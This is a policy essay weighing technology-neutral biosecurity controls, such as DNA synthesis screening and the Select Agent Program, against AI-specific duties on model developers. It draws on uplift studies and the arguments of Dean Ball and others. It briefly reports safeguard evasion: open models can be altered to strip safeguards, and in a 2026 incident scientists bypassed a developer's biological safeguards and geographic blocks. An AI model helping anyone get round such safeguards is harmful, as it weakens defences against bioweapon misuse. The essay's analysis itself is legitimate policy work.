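# Technology-neutral versus AI-specific regulation of biological misuse risk

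## What the law can regulate, and what "technology-neutral" means

Biological misuse is the deliberate use of a pathogen or toxin to cause harm. People attempted it long before artificial intelligence could help them. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) cites cases including the Rajneesh followers who put Salmonella on American salad bars in 1984, the Aum Shinrikyo cult's anthrax attempts in Japan in 1993 and the anthrax letters of 2001 in the United States. Nearly every state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned such weapons since 1975, and national rules also control dangerous pathogens, laboratory research and, more recently, the trade in synthetic DNA. In 2023 a US executive order directed officials to assess how AI could raise the risk. Legislators must now also decide what requirements, if any, to place on AI systems themselves.

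Lawmakers can use either of two kinds of rule, or combine them. A technology-neutral rule applies to a dangerous agent, material, capability or act, regardless of the technology used. An AI-specific rule puts duties on AI models, or on those who develop or deploy them, because they are AI. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, make a similar distinction: technology-neutral regulation governs activities and their consequences, and technology-specific regulation governs a particular technical implementation. Many real rules fall between the two, and lawyers use "neutral" in several senses.

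### From intent to release

*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the path to deliberate harm into a planning phase and a physical phase. In the planning phase, a person forms an intent, gathers knowledge and sometimes designs a change to an organism or a toxin. In the physical phase, the person acquires materials, works with them in a laboratory and releases the result. Real projects return to earlier steps and repeat them. Scientists with a legitimate project go through most of the same steps short of release, so many of the possible rules would also affect people who mean no harm.

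The border between the two phases matters a good deal in the argument over AI. A CSET explainer on AI and biological risk describes an AI-enabled design as a digital prediction, which harms nobody until someone produces it in the real world. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* divides the path into six slightly different steps and rates the difficulty of each. It rates creating and testing the pathogen as high in time, cost, knowledge and resources, and forming the intent, making a plan and obtaining the biological data as low. These ratings are notional and date from 2024. The border has also become less clear. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, describes autonomous laboratories that use AI to run experiments with little or no human participation.

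A rule can apply at any of these stages, but what it regulates differs from one to the next. At the intent stage it applies to a person, and short of arresting that person the law can mostly only deter. Batalis suggests better disease surveillance and better methods of tracing an agent to its source, so that a would-be attacker expects to fail or be caught. Knowledge is hard to regulate because vaccine researchers and attackers would read the same papers, and scientists write those papers in enough detail for others to repeat the work. At the design stage a rule can cover software, which need not be AI, since biologists have modified pathogens for decades and ordinary modelling programs already speed up the work.

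When someone acquires materials, the law has tangible targets. A rule can apply to a pathogen or a piece of DNA, to the equipment that makes it, or to the person who wants to buy it. A legal or commercial check on such physical things is called a material control. The main American example is the Federal Select Agent Program, which requires every entity in the country that possesses, uses or transfers certain high-risk pathogens and toxins to register. Material controls have a long history in this field, and Wang and colleagues list them with nonproliferation regimes and international oversight as the tools governments have relied on to restrict chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

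Rules can also target individual research projects. Under guidelines from the National Institutes of Health, the US medical research agency, a committee at the scientist's own institution reviews work with recombinant or synthetic DNA before it starts. Finally, criminal law covers the act of releasing a biological agent, whatever the means, but a prosecutor can only punish a release that has already happened.

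Rules differ in how they are enforced as well as in what they target. Apart from the Select Agent Program, the American research oversight that Batalis catalogued in 2024 applied only to federally funded work, so a privately funded laboratory could do the same experiment without that oversight. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that little had changed: no single federal law governs biosafety and biosecurity, and only the Select Agent Program carries enforceable legal penalties. A technology-neutral rule can therefore still miss a large group of people for reasons unrelated to technology.

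### AI models, synthetic DNA and the machines that make it

A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of task, including biology. Wang and colleagues explain that when developers train a language model to fill in missing words across a vast body of text, the model forms an internal representation that is also useful for tasks it wasn't trained on. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, a model is general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many downstream products.

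A biological AI model is a specialised model trained mainly on biological data. Users might use it to predict the structure of a protein or design a new stretch of DNA. Chatbots are mostly relevant to the knowledge stage of misuse and biological models to the design stage, but the division is loose because some science-focused chatbots may also generate research ideas and propose experiments.

The developer of either sort of model can keep it on private servers or publish its weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues point out that someone can fine-tune a model, meaning train it further for their own purpose, without knowing how the original developer built it and without the original developer knowing that purpose. A duty on "the developer" could then apply to the original developer or to anyone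 who fine-tuned the model, and they may be in different countries.

A model safeguard is a measure applied to the AI system itself, such as refusals to answer, filters, account monitoring, restricted access or the removal of hazardous training data. These safeguards are meant to limit uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system compared with the other resources they have. The comparison matters because, as Batalis notes, much of what a chatbot can explain is also in libraries, online guides and published papers.

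*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* compares a misuse scenario without AI, which has probability p and consequence c, with the same scenario with AI, which has probability p′ and consequence c′. AI adds risk if it raises either term without lowering the other by more. The paper assumes, until proven otherwise, that AI-assisted and traditional engineering can reach outcomes of similar consequence. That leaves the difference between p′ and p to be measured, and the data to measure it did not exist in 2024.

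Synthetic DNA is DNA that a machine builds from a sequence on a computer. Laboratories buy it by mail from specialist companies. In synthesis screening, the supplier checks both the customer and the sequence before shipping an order of synthetic DNA or RNA. The sequence check should flag sequences of concern, which are stretches of genetic code linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA inside the user's own laboratory. No supplier ships the finished DNA, so a rule has to apply to the machine or its sale.

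### Three senses of "neutral"

Technology neutrality became a principle of European law through telecommunications. The EU's 2002 framework called on national regulators to make rules that neither impose nor favour a particular type of technology (quoted in *On technology neutral policies for e-identity*). The term later spread to data protection, online platforms and AI, and its meaning loosened. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that advocates use it in "a number of divergent senses". Almada, in *Technology neutrality in European Union digital regulation*, still finds no consensus on its meaning.

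Scholars also classify the meanings differently. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015), in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, distinguish standards that fix a result and leave the means open, rules that apply the same principles to every technology, and a regulator's refusal to pick winners. Hildebrandt and Tielemans (2013), in *Data Protection by Design and Technology Neutral Law*, classify them by legislators' goals: protecting human rights against threatening designs, leaving room for innovation, and preventing the law from becoming outdated too quickly. For rules on biology, the most useful distinction is between a rule's wording, its effect, and its treatment of tools that do not exist yet.

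A rule is neutral in wording if its text does not single out a technology. According to Wang and colleagues, European law on genetically modified crops fails this test because it targets crops altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random genetic changes, to produce crops with similar commercial traits that the law does not cover. Those crops may carry comparable or greater risks.

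A rule is neutral in effect if it places equal burdens on technologies that pose the same problem, which neutral wording does not guarantee. EU telecoms law applies the same competition test to every kind of network, yet Maxwell and Bourreau found that the test often leads to uneven remedies, such as requiring copper networks, but not others, to give rivals access to their lines. Kamecke and Koerber (2008), also writing about EU telecoms law, conclude that judging whether a policy is neutral requires an economic analysis of its effects.

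Naming a technology can also make a law more even-handed. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, suggests that a law might reasonably restrict unsolicited faxes more tightly than unsolicited emails because their costs differ. Hildebrandt and Tielemans argue that achieving technology neutrality sometimes requires technology-specific law.

Neutrality about future tools is the hardest to obtain. In an example from Bennett Moses, a law that requires ABS brakes favours one existing product, while a law that sets a maximum stopping distance on a wet road lets all existing brakes compete on equal terms. But a new kind of car that had poor brakes and bounced harmlessly off anything it hit would break the second law, even though it served the law's purpose of saving lives. Legislators can keep making the goal more general, but the most general version is a duty to act so as to preserve human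 life, which no manufacturer could turn into a design.

Bennett Moses therefore advises legislators to make rules as general as they can be while still working, and to leave the detail to an expert agency that can revise it faster than a parliament can. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, reaches a similar compromise, that legislators should avoid tying rules to particular technologies only as far as people can still understand clearly enough what they must do.

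Maxwell and Bourreau warn that standards which set a result but leave the means open are harder for small companies to follow and can cost regulators more to verify. They doubt that such standards suit cases where compliance is difficult to check and the danger is high. Their example is nuclear safety, but work with dangerous pathogens seems to fit too.

A duty to screen DNA orders is technology-neutral in some senses but not others. It applies however the customer arrived at the sequence, so it is neutral about AI. But it is specific to DNA synthesis, and a legislator who wanted neutrality among all sources of dangerous biological material would need a different rule. Its effect may also be uneven. The Congressional Research Service cites a warning from NIST, the US standards agency, that AI could design sequences of concern that current screening tools miss. As for future changes in technology,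 the newest US screening policy leaves NIST to write the technical standards. Almada regards this kind of delegation, in which the policymaker leaves somebody else to decide which technical details matter, as the one thing that all versions of technology neutrality share.

In the American debate over AI, the phrase has a more political use. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, argues that because regulation should be technology-neutral, neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. The European Commission meant nearly the opposite in 2021 when it proposed the AI Act, a law specifically about AI. It called the Act's definition of AI technology-neutral because the definition favoured no particular technique for building an AI system. The Act may not be neutral even in that sense. CERRE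 (2025), a Brussels research centre, argues that parts of it risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements. Someone who asks for technology-neutral rules on biological risk may therefore want no duties on AI developers at all, or duties that treat all AI developers alike.

### Five rules, from neutral to AI-specific

Existing laws range from technology-neutral to AI-specific. The law of murder is at the neutral end. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, remarks that killing is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models are at the other end, and three American rules on biology fall in between.

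| Rule | What triggers it | Who carries the duty | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of murder | Killing a person | Everyone | Nowhere |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Possessing, using or transferring certain high-risk pathogens or toxins | Any entity in the United States that does so | Nowhere |
| US policy on synthesis screening, November 2026 | Purchase of synthetic DNA or a benchtop synthesizer by a recipient of federal life sciences funding | The buyer and the supplier | Among the reasons for the policy |
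| US policy on high-risk research, July 2026 | A plan to create or modify an agent in a way that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain of function | Those who plan the research | The policy covers plans that grew out of computer modelling |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the market | The model's provider | The model is the target |

Like the law of murder, the Select Agent Program applies whether or not AI was used, but it is less general because it covers only certain types of agent and toxin. It does not cover an organism outside those types, whether a scientist or a computer program designed it.

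The White House wrote the screening policy with the convergence of AI and biology in mind. It required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy only from certified suppliers, which must verify both the customer and the sequence. The Congressional Research Service reads the policy as placing compliance on suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on the developers of AI models or biological design software.

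The research policy addresses AI more directly. It covers "gain of function" research, which modifies a pathogen to make it more dangerous, and expressly includes plans for such work that came out of computational research. It does not prohibit the computational research itself, including the development of models that could design new biological agents, unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, takes part.

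The widest gap in the table is between the research policy and the AI Act. The duties above it fall on people who handle, buy, sell or study biological material, while those below it fall on a company that may never have done any laboratory work. The provider of a general-purpose model has basic duties under the Act even if nobody ever asks the model about biology. It has stricter duties if the model passes a compute threshold, a legal trigger based on the amount of computation used in training.

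A legislator could also write an intermediate rule that puts duties on the maker of any software that can design a dangerous pathogen, whether or not the software uses AI. This law would be neutral about AI but would still regulate software developers. A single scale from neutral to specific tends to obscure the difference between whether AI triggers a duty and whether AI companies carry it.

A measure's title is a poor guide to its place on the scale. The US government's 2023 executive order on artificial intelligence included a control on materials, a requirement for DNA synthesis screening. The order and its accompanying framework made DNA suppliers attest that they screened purchases for federally funded projects.

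The two sides overlap in a similar way. In a 2026 open letter, AI companies, life scientists and biotechnology developers asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA and the equipment that makes it. In June of that year, the AI company Anthropic proposed a two-part framework for governments. One part would require developers of the most advanced models to test for catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, publish the results and answer to a government agency. The other covers how society can prepare for biological and cyber threats that AI may accelerate.

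## The case for regulating biology, whatever tools are used

Advocates of technology-neutral rules point out that text about a pathogen or toxin cannot infect anyone, and that turning it into a weapon takes physical work. An attacker needs goods and services for that work, and a government can license and inspect the suppliers. Knowledge and software are harder to contain because anyone who has a copy can make another. Controls on the physical work can also stop attackers who never use AI. Some advocates conclude that governments should write no AI-specific rules on biological misuse, while others conclude only that controls on materials should come first.

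### Agents, skills and suppliers

Biological agents clearly cause the harm, but that doesn't settle where a legislator should intervene. Batalis points out that a pathogen that stays inside a test tube or a suitable laboratory infects nobody, and a chatbot's answer is several steps further from causing an infection. A sealed vial of anthrax bacteria harms nobody either, yet the Select Agent Program requires its owner to register. Advocates of regulating biology also have to show that an attacker cannot avoid the physical steps, and that governments can control those steps better than software.

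For the physical steps, proponents argue that knowing how to do something is different from having the skill to do it. Dean Ball, an American policy analyst, wrote in early 2024 that ChatGPT might tell him how to make an elaborate French hare dish, but he still wouldn't be able to cook it. He saw a similar limit in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. A predicted structure does not show how a protein will behave among the millions of others in a cell, so scientists still had to run experiments. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

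AI could lower this barrier by coaching novices at the bench or by running the equipment itself. In December 2024 Batalis thought that AI agents controlling automated laboratories were a more realistic worry in chemistry than in biology, where the tasks vary more and cells have to stay alive. That judgement is now two years old. Even with automation, the physical step would remain, but a machine would perform it, and a rule could apply to the machine's owner. Cloud laboratories, which run experiments that customers order remotely, had no biosecurity obligations when Batalis wrote, though many of the leading companies had adopted their own practices. Options for stricter oversight included having a person approve each requested experiment and keeping logs.

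No government could vet every buyer of ordinary laboratory goods, which go to schools, community laboratories and hobbyists as well as research institutes. Material controls therefore have to concentrate on a few items, such as listed pathogens, synthetic DNA and the machines that make it. Even for these, suppliers have to verify each customer's identity, credentials and legitimate need for the order. Batalis describes all three checks as potentially slow and costly. There are many research institutions, the newest start-ups are little known, and scientists change employers often. Some experts have proposed a central verification service, which would spare each supplier the work and could detect customers who behave oddly across several suppliers.

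The advantage of covering misuse that doesn't involve AI is easier to establish. The Rajneesh, Aum Shinrikyo and anthrax-letter cases all happened before anyone had a capable chatbot, so a model safeguard would have stopped none of them. Batalis asks policymakers to counter biological threats "regardless of source", including laboratory accidents and natural outbreaks. Better disease surveillance, diagnostic tests and vaccines help against all of these threats. A government that pays for them benefits even if AI turns out to add little risk.

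### Ball's argument that AI is the wrong layer

Ball was replying to people who wanted to regulate AI models because of biological risk. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had told the US Senate that within two to three years AI could greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale biological attack. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, had called for government to enforce safety measures on open models, for example through licensing, liability and fines. Ball complained that neither had published much evidence, but his larger objection was that neither had explained how a government would enforce such rules against the people who mattered.

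Ball expected that companies would mostly obey, but that somebody planning a biological attack would not worry about a fine. The government would have to prevent that person from getting capable models at all. Training a model requires data, software and computing power. Large genomic data sets, the software tools and many finished models were free online. One of his examples was CodonBERT, a model that designs mRNA sequences. Its developers trained it on four Nvidia chips costing $15,000 to $20,000 in total, and he estimated that renting the same computing power would cost about $1,000.

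To keep such tools from an attacker, a government would therefore have to remove them from the internet for everyone. Safety standards for open models would not be enough, because the attacker could download a compliant model and alter it. Ball concluded that only something like China's national internet filter could enforce the policy. He also did not think that regulating only the most advanced developers would help, since others soon catch up. The French company Mistral had already released an open model about a quarter the size of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 that matched it on performance tests.

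He proposed four measures instead:

- export controls on equipment that synthesises DNA and RNA;
- mandatory synthesis screening;
- customer identity checks at data centres and cloud laboratories;
- diplomacy to persuade as many countries as possible to do the same.

The check at data centres is an odd item on this list, since it controls access to computing power, not anything biological. Ball seems to have distinguished things that a supplier has to provide, which can be controlled, from things that anyone can copy. Computing power is in the first group, although a rule about it could easily be AI-specific.

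Ball also doubted that chatbots helped attackers much, relying on a study that RAND, an American research institute, had published the week before. According to Peppin and colleagues, the researchers randomly assigned 45 people to plan a hypothetical attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. Scorers found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. The study covered only planning, used models available before 2024, and did not rule out that later models would help more.

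Views at RAND have since diverged. Another RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argues that current models do raise the risk. It calls for better tests of whether a model can guide a user through the key elements of success, and suggests that developers could use the results to make models safer before release, though broader interventions may still be necessary. OpenAI also changed its assessment. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, reports that the company classed its ChatGPT Agent system as having high capability in biology because it might meaningfully help novices. Such a classification is partly a precaution and is weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial.

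These developments weaken Ball's claim about chatbots but not most of his argument, because his points about physical steps and enforcement never depended on the RAND result. If models now help novices to plan, more people may reach the stage of ordering materials, which would make checks at that stage more valuable. It would also be a reason to act on the models, to reduce the number of people who get that far.

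### Defences downstream of the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their scepticism about claims made for AI, reached a similar position by a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that the main defences against misuse should lie downstream of the model, where an attacker tries to use its output, because a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, but an email provider can scan the message for fraud when it arrives.

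A DNA supplier is in a position somewhat like an email provider's. It has a customer's name, address and requested sequence, while a chatbot may have only a question that a vaccine researcher could also ask. This advantage for downstream defences is smaller when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can see an account's history and ask for proof of identity. Ball has since compared this kind of screening to fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, which weighs many signals about a transaction and adds a further check when the answer is unclear. Once someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer can no longer see that user's activity.

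Peppin and colleagues, who include Kapoor, applied similar reasoning to every step from idea to release. They found no empirical study linking better access to information through a language model to success at the later steps. They concluded that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from the models of the time, and advised researchers to study how AI affects every stage, including access to materials, skills and laboratories. Several of the authors worked at Cohere and Mistral, two AI developers that would have to meet any new duties. Their conclusion about risk also rests largely on studies from 2023 and 2024, so it has held up less well than their advice on research methods.

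Their paper would still have lawmakers pay attention to AI, but recommends shifting that attention from all general-purpose models to models built or adapted for biology.

Some scientists who build AI models for biology would prefer that rules not target the models. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *The Double-Edged Sword* reports that David Baker, director of the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington, considers physical barriers such as laboratories and DNA synthesis equipment the "appropriate place to regulate". Baker's institute designs proteins with AI, so he knows the field well, and rules on the software would also affect his work.

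### Neither kind of rule reaches everyone

On enforcement, Ball holds AI rules to a stricter standard than material controls. He rejected rules on models because a determined attacker could get round them, but he said only that his own proposals would reduce risk, not eliminate it. If partial success is enough to justify checking DNA orders, it might also justify imposing a duty on AI developers.

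Batalis gives lists of dangerous pathogens as an example of imperfect oversight that still leaves the public safer than no oversight would. Such lists leave out some harmful agents, cannot include unknown ones, and do not stop a well-informed attacker. She reasons similarly about chatbot safeguards, which committed users can defeat but which may deter less motivated people.

A duty that covers only a few large AI companies could be worth having. If the most capable models run on those companies' servers, the duty applies to the tools that would help an attacker most, at least until models that anyone can download become as capable. Its value depends on how long that takes and on who the attackers are. A novice who would have used the most convenient commercial chatbot is easier to stop than a trained biologist who can run and modify a model at home.

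Ball himself came to accept much of this. In a September 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he supported measuring and reducing risks at the most advanced companies, in the hope that enough responsible developers elsewhere would adopt the same practices. He still believed a government could not reliably stop someone from building an open model for a malicious purpose, and that trying to be certain would require massive intrusion into private life. But he no longer treated this as a reason to do nothing about models. He said officials he had worked with assumed that every available measure was incomplete and asked what level of risk they could accept.

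Material controls also have gaps, particularly abroad. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) finds that screening has become central to biosecurity policy in several places, including the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand, but that global uptake is uneven. Many suppliers, especially in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit obligation to screen, often because their governments have not yet considered the problem. An American statute cannot bind those suppliers directly, just as it cannot bind a foreign AI developer.

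Screening coverage is also incomplete within the United States, because federal policy works through research funding and an attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* notes that the 2024 framework set no mandatory rules for manufacturers or customers outside federally funded work.

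Some of the difference Ball relied on remains. A DNA supplier decides on each order separately, so one that misses a dangerous order can still refuse the next, whereas a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. Benchtop synthesizers fall in between, because the owner can go on making DNA long after the sale. The case for material controls is therefore strongest where a supplier deals with the customer repeatedly, and the case against AI rules is strongest for models that people have already downloaded. The case against AI rules is weaker for a chatbot that a company runs on its own servers, because the company can also refuse the next request.

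### Free inquiry

Ball's second reason for not regulating models themselves was that he saw software as a form of knowledge, and therefore as close to speech. Anyone may write a biology textbook and put it online, though a public school chooses which textbooks its pupils use. Similarly, he thought a regulator could reasonably set standards for AI in medical devices, and an agency could refuse to buy a poor model. But a law banning substandard models altogether would, in his view, be like a law banning unapproved textbooks. He believed the state could regulate specialised equipment, even strictly, with much less harm to thought and research.

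Regulating AI tools specifically would heavily burden biologists. According to Batalis, academic groups built many of the AI tools used in biology and published them openly, partly so that other scientists could check the work. If the law required these groups to keep their models private, they would need to run a secure online service, and many lack the money and staff to do so. An attacker might want the same capabilities that make the tools useful, so a safeguard that blocks harmful designs could also block valuable ones. Researchers with small budgets could lose the most, since they use these tools to avoid expensive equipment and experiments.

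Ball also said in the 2025 interview that he had first defended open models because he feared a handful of AI companies would acquire too much power, and he thought wide access to the technology would help prevent this. By then he was less sure, and he allowed that open models might turn out to be a mistake.

These arguments are strongest against laws that ban publication or require a licence to release a model. They are much weaker against requiring a large company to test its own product, monitor accounts or publish a safety plan, since none of these duties stops a scientist from publishing. A later draft statute by Ball reflects this difference by including transparency measures for only the largest AI developers, to avoid burdening small businesses and start-ups.

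Material controls also restrict inquiry, because experiments are as much a part of science as computer programs, and a scientist who cannot obtain a pathogen or a piece of DNA cannot do the experiments that require it. Customer checks can be hardest on people outside well-known institutions, and Batalis reports concerns about equity and about discouraging the public from taking part in the life sciences. American law has long accepted restrictions of this kind for the most dangerous pathogens. The free-inquiry argument therefore favours material controls only if they are narrow enough to leave most laboratories unaffected. A check on a limited list of sequences may be narrow enough, but a check on all laboratory supplies would not be.

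### No AI rules, or materials first

The strong version of the technology-neutral position is that governments should have no AI-specific rules on biological misuse. The weak version is that they should establish material controls first and treat model safeguards as a supplement. The premises about physical steps support the weak version fairly directly, but they are not enough for the strong one, because a step can be essential to an attack without being the only useful place to prevent it. A defender of the strong version must also show that rules on AI would achieve almost nothing, or that their burdens would outweigh their benefits. Ball tried to show this with arguments about enforcement and free inquiry.

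His 2024 essay is therefore close to the strong version, at least for mandatory rules on models. He thought the best response to AI-related biological risk was to regulate almost every part of the production chain except AI. The American Enterprise Institute commentary that opposes any regulation of AI as such takes the strong position more broadly, but doesn't develop it for biology. Baker's remark about the appropriate place to regulate leans the same way, but one remark doesn't show whether he would oppose every duty on a model's developer. *The Double-Edged Sword* itself favours mandatory testing of AI systems and stricter rules for physical supply chains.

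Batalis holds the weak version. She says governments should pursue model safeguards as "one tool in a larger safety toolkit", and she also warns against relying too heavily on DNA screening, which cannot prevent every kind of biological risk. CSET's explainer likewise recommends safeguards throughout the process and warns that attention to AI alone could distract from older gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor also fit the weak version, since they want defences to be mainly downstream, which leaves room for some upstream. Kapoor later signed the June 2026 open letter supporting compulsory DNA screening (Berkman Klein Center, *An Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, 2026).

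Ball has moved from the strong version to something near the weak one. He opposed SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI models, in 2024 and supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. He told 80,000 Hours that he changed his mind partly because of OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, which convinced him that capabilities would rise quickly. By then he also considered catastrophic misuse an obvious threat. He scorned the idea that holding the attacker legally responsible was enough, arguing that suing Al-Qaeda after a pandemic would be little comfort.

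Under the plan he described in that interview, developers would monitor how people use their models and report serious concerns to law enforcement. DNA suppliers and the makers of synthesis machines would check sequences and customers. If an attacker got past these safeguards, disease surveillance, cleaner indoor air and rapid vaccine production would limit the damage. Ball had worked on revising the federal rules for DNA screening during his five months in the White House in 2025.

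Ball would rely on liability to encourage much of the work on model safeguards. A court could judge whether a company had taken reasonable care without a statute about AI, so legislators could obtain some of these safeguards through a technology-neutral rule. Ball acknowledged a serious weakness in this approach. The damage from a pandemic could far exceed what any company could pay, and a company that would go bankrupt either way has little reason to spend more on preventing the worst case. He called this the standard argument for regulation.

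Ball's 2026 proposals concern AI companies more directly. Ball and Frazier (2026) argue in *Kicking the Tires* that the US administration has no authority to make companies submit advanced models for vetting, and suggest a voluntary scheme run by existing agencies. The immediate worry in that case was hacking. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, Ball later proposed that government-certified auditors check each AI company against its own published safety framework, so that the law would regulate companies rather than individual models. In June 2026, he announced in *That Untravell'd World* that he would join OpenAI in July to lead a policy team. He had turned towards AI-specific measures before that appointment, but his employer now has a direct interest in how legislators design them.

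## The case for rules aimed at AI models

Most people who want duties on AI developers also want checks on DNA orders. In *AI and biosecurity*, a 2024 article in *Science*, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called mandatory screening critical but insufficient and asked governments to also evaluate the most advanced biological AI models before release. Several of them work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which studies epidemics and biological threats. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center and at CSIS, a Washington think tank, have since made related proposals, some of which also cover general-purpose models.

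The case has five premises. The need for expertise has protected the public from biological attacks, and AI can supply some of that expertise. Some ways of making a weapon don't involve a supplier who checks orders. An AI company may notice a dangerous customer before any supplier does. Only the developer can hold a model back for testing, and nobody can recall published weights. Whoever creates a risk should pay for managing it. These premises support different rules. The chance of noticing a dangerous customer early supports duties on models that companies run themselves, while the inability to recall weights is a concern about open-weight models.

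### Expertise as a barrier

Developing biological weapons once required the staff of a large institution. According to CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, the American programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people and Japan's around 3,000, including hundreds of the country's top medical experts. In the 1990s, Aum Shinrikyo had fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars. The cult completed many of the steps in developing a biological weapon but failed.

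*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Belfer Center report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), attributes that failure to specific gaps in knowledge that current AI systems could plausibly have filled. Nobody can test this claim about the past, but it suggests that AI might most help a group that already has money, a motive and some scientific training but is short of advice. A state weapons programme might gain less because it can hire its own experts, and a complete beginner might gain less because they would still have to learn to work in a laboratory.

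Evidence that AI supplies expertise has grown since the RAND study that Ball relied on. Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites controlled trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds produced significantly stronger plans for acquiring a biological weapon when they could use a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on computer-based biology tasks in which novices with a chatbot were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

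Both findings concern work on paper or on a screen. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also cite a 2025 laboratory study, but it had ten participants and its results were only "consistent with skills-based uplift". They conclude that AI can substantially lower information barriers, but that the need for hands-on laboratory skill remains a significant barrier.

Some developers now accept that their own models could help people make biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic classed two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as able to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with basic technical training. In a company exercise on beneficial research, pairs of generalist biologists also used the models to design laboratory protocols. One pair spent about 16 hours on a task that graders thought could otherwise take 40 to 95 working days. The graders rated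 the pairs' designs as comparable to or better than those of specialist teams, but the exercise did not require anyone to carry them out.

In her testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) said that chatbots could increase the number of people capable of an attack, while biological AI models could increase the harm an attack does. This second danger was mostly a forecast when she spoke. CSIS had written four months earlier that such tools could not yet design a pandemic pathogen from scratch. But by the time she testified, researchers had used AI to design complete, working genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, which Pannu took as a sign of where the field was going.

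### Before and beyond the DNA order

Synthesis screening works only on attackers who order from a supplier that screens. Many pathogens and toxins exist in nature, a laboratory employee can steal a sample, and some countries do not require suppliers to screen. None of the attackers in the 1984, 1993 and 2001 cases needed synthetic DNA. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the chemistry for making DNA is decades old and routinely used around the world, so a rule on suppliers could never cover every source.

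A simplified CSIS diagram of the path to a weapon shows screening acting at one step and model safeguards at six. This count somewhat overstates the advantage of model safeguards, because an attacker might find the advice a chatbot withholds elsewhere, whereas a supplier who refuses an order withholds something the attacker needs.

Other technology-neutral rules cover some of the routes that screening misses. The Select Agent Program, for example, already governs who may hold the pathogens a thief would most want. The anthrax letters are a poor example for either side, since the sender, whom Sherwood-Randall and colleagues describe as an insider with laboratory access, would have needed neither a DNA supplier nor a chatbot. This premise shows that screening needs a supplement, but the other premises are needed to show that the supplement should be a rule about AI.

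Advocates think an AI company's best chance to help prevent an attack comes before the attacker orders anything. Someone planning an attack may start by asking a model questions, and a company that runs the model on its own servers can see those questions in sequence. Experts told the Nuclear Threat Initiative that even "the number or pattern of queries" could be a useful warning sign for a company hosting a biological design tool. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the host could then ask for more proof of identity, restrict the output, send the case to a human reviewer or notify the police. They would also require developers, cloud providers and research institutions to report evidence of malicious use to a federal body.

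An incident from September 2026 shows both the promise and the difficulty of requiring AI developers to report suspicious users. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including measures that block access from certain parts of the world. The company had noticed them, but they were working scientists, and Anthropic did not claim that they meant any harm. A scientist impatient with a refusal and an attacker hiding a purpose can behave in much the same way. If the law set the bar for reporting too low, police would receive the names of many innocent biologists, and researchers might stop asking legitimate questions.

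### Releases that nobody can undo

Before a model is released, its developer decides who may run it, so governments and outside experts can test it only with the developer's permission. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST, does this testing, and companies take part voluntarily. If the developer then publishes the weights, testers can still find a danger, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

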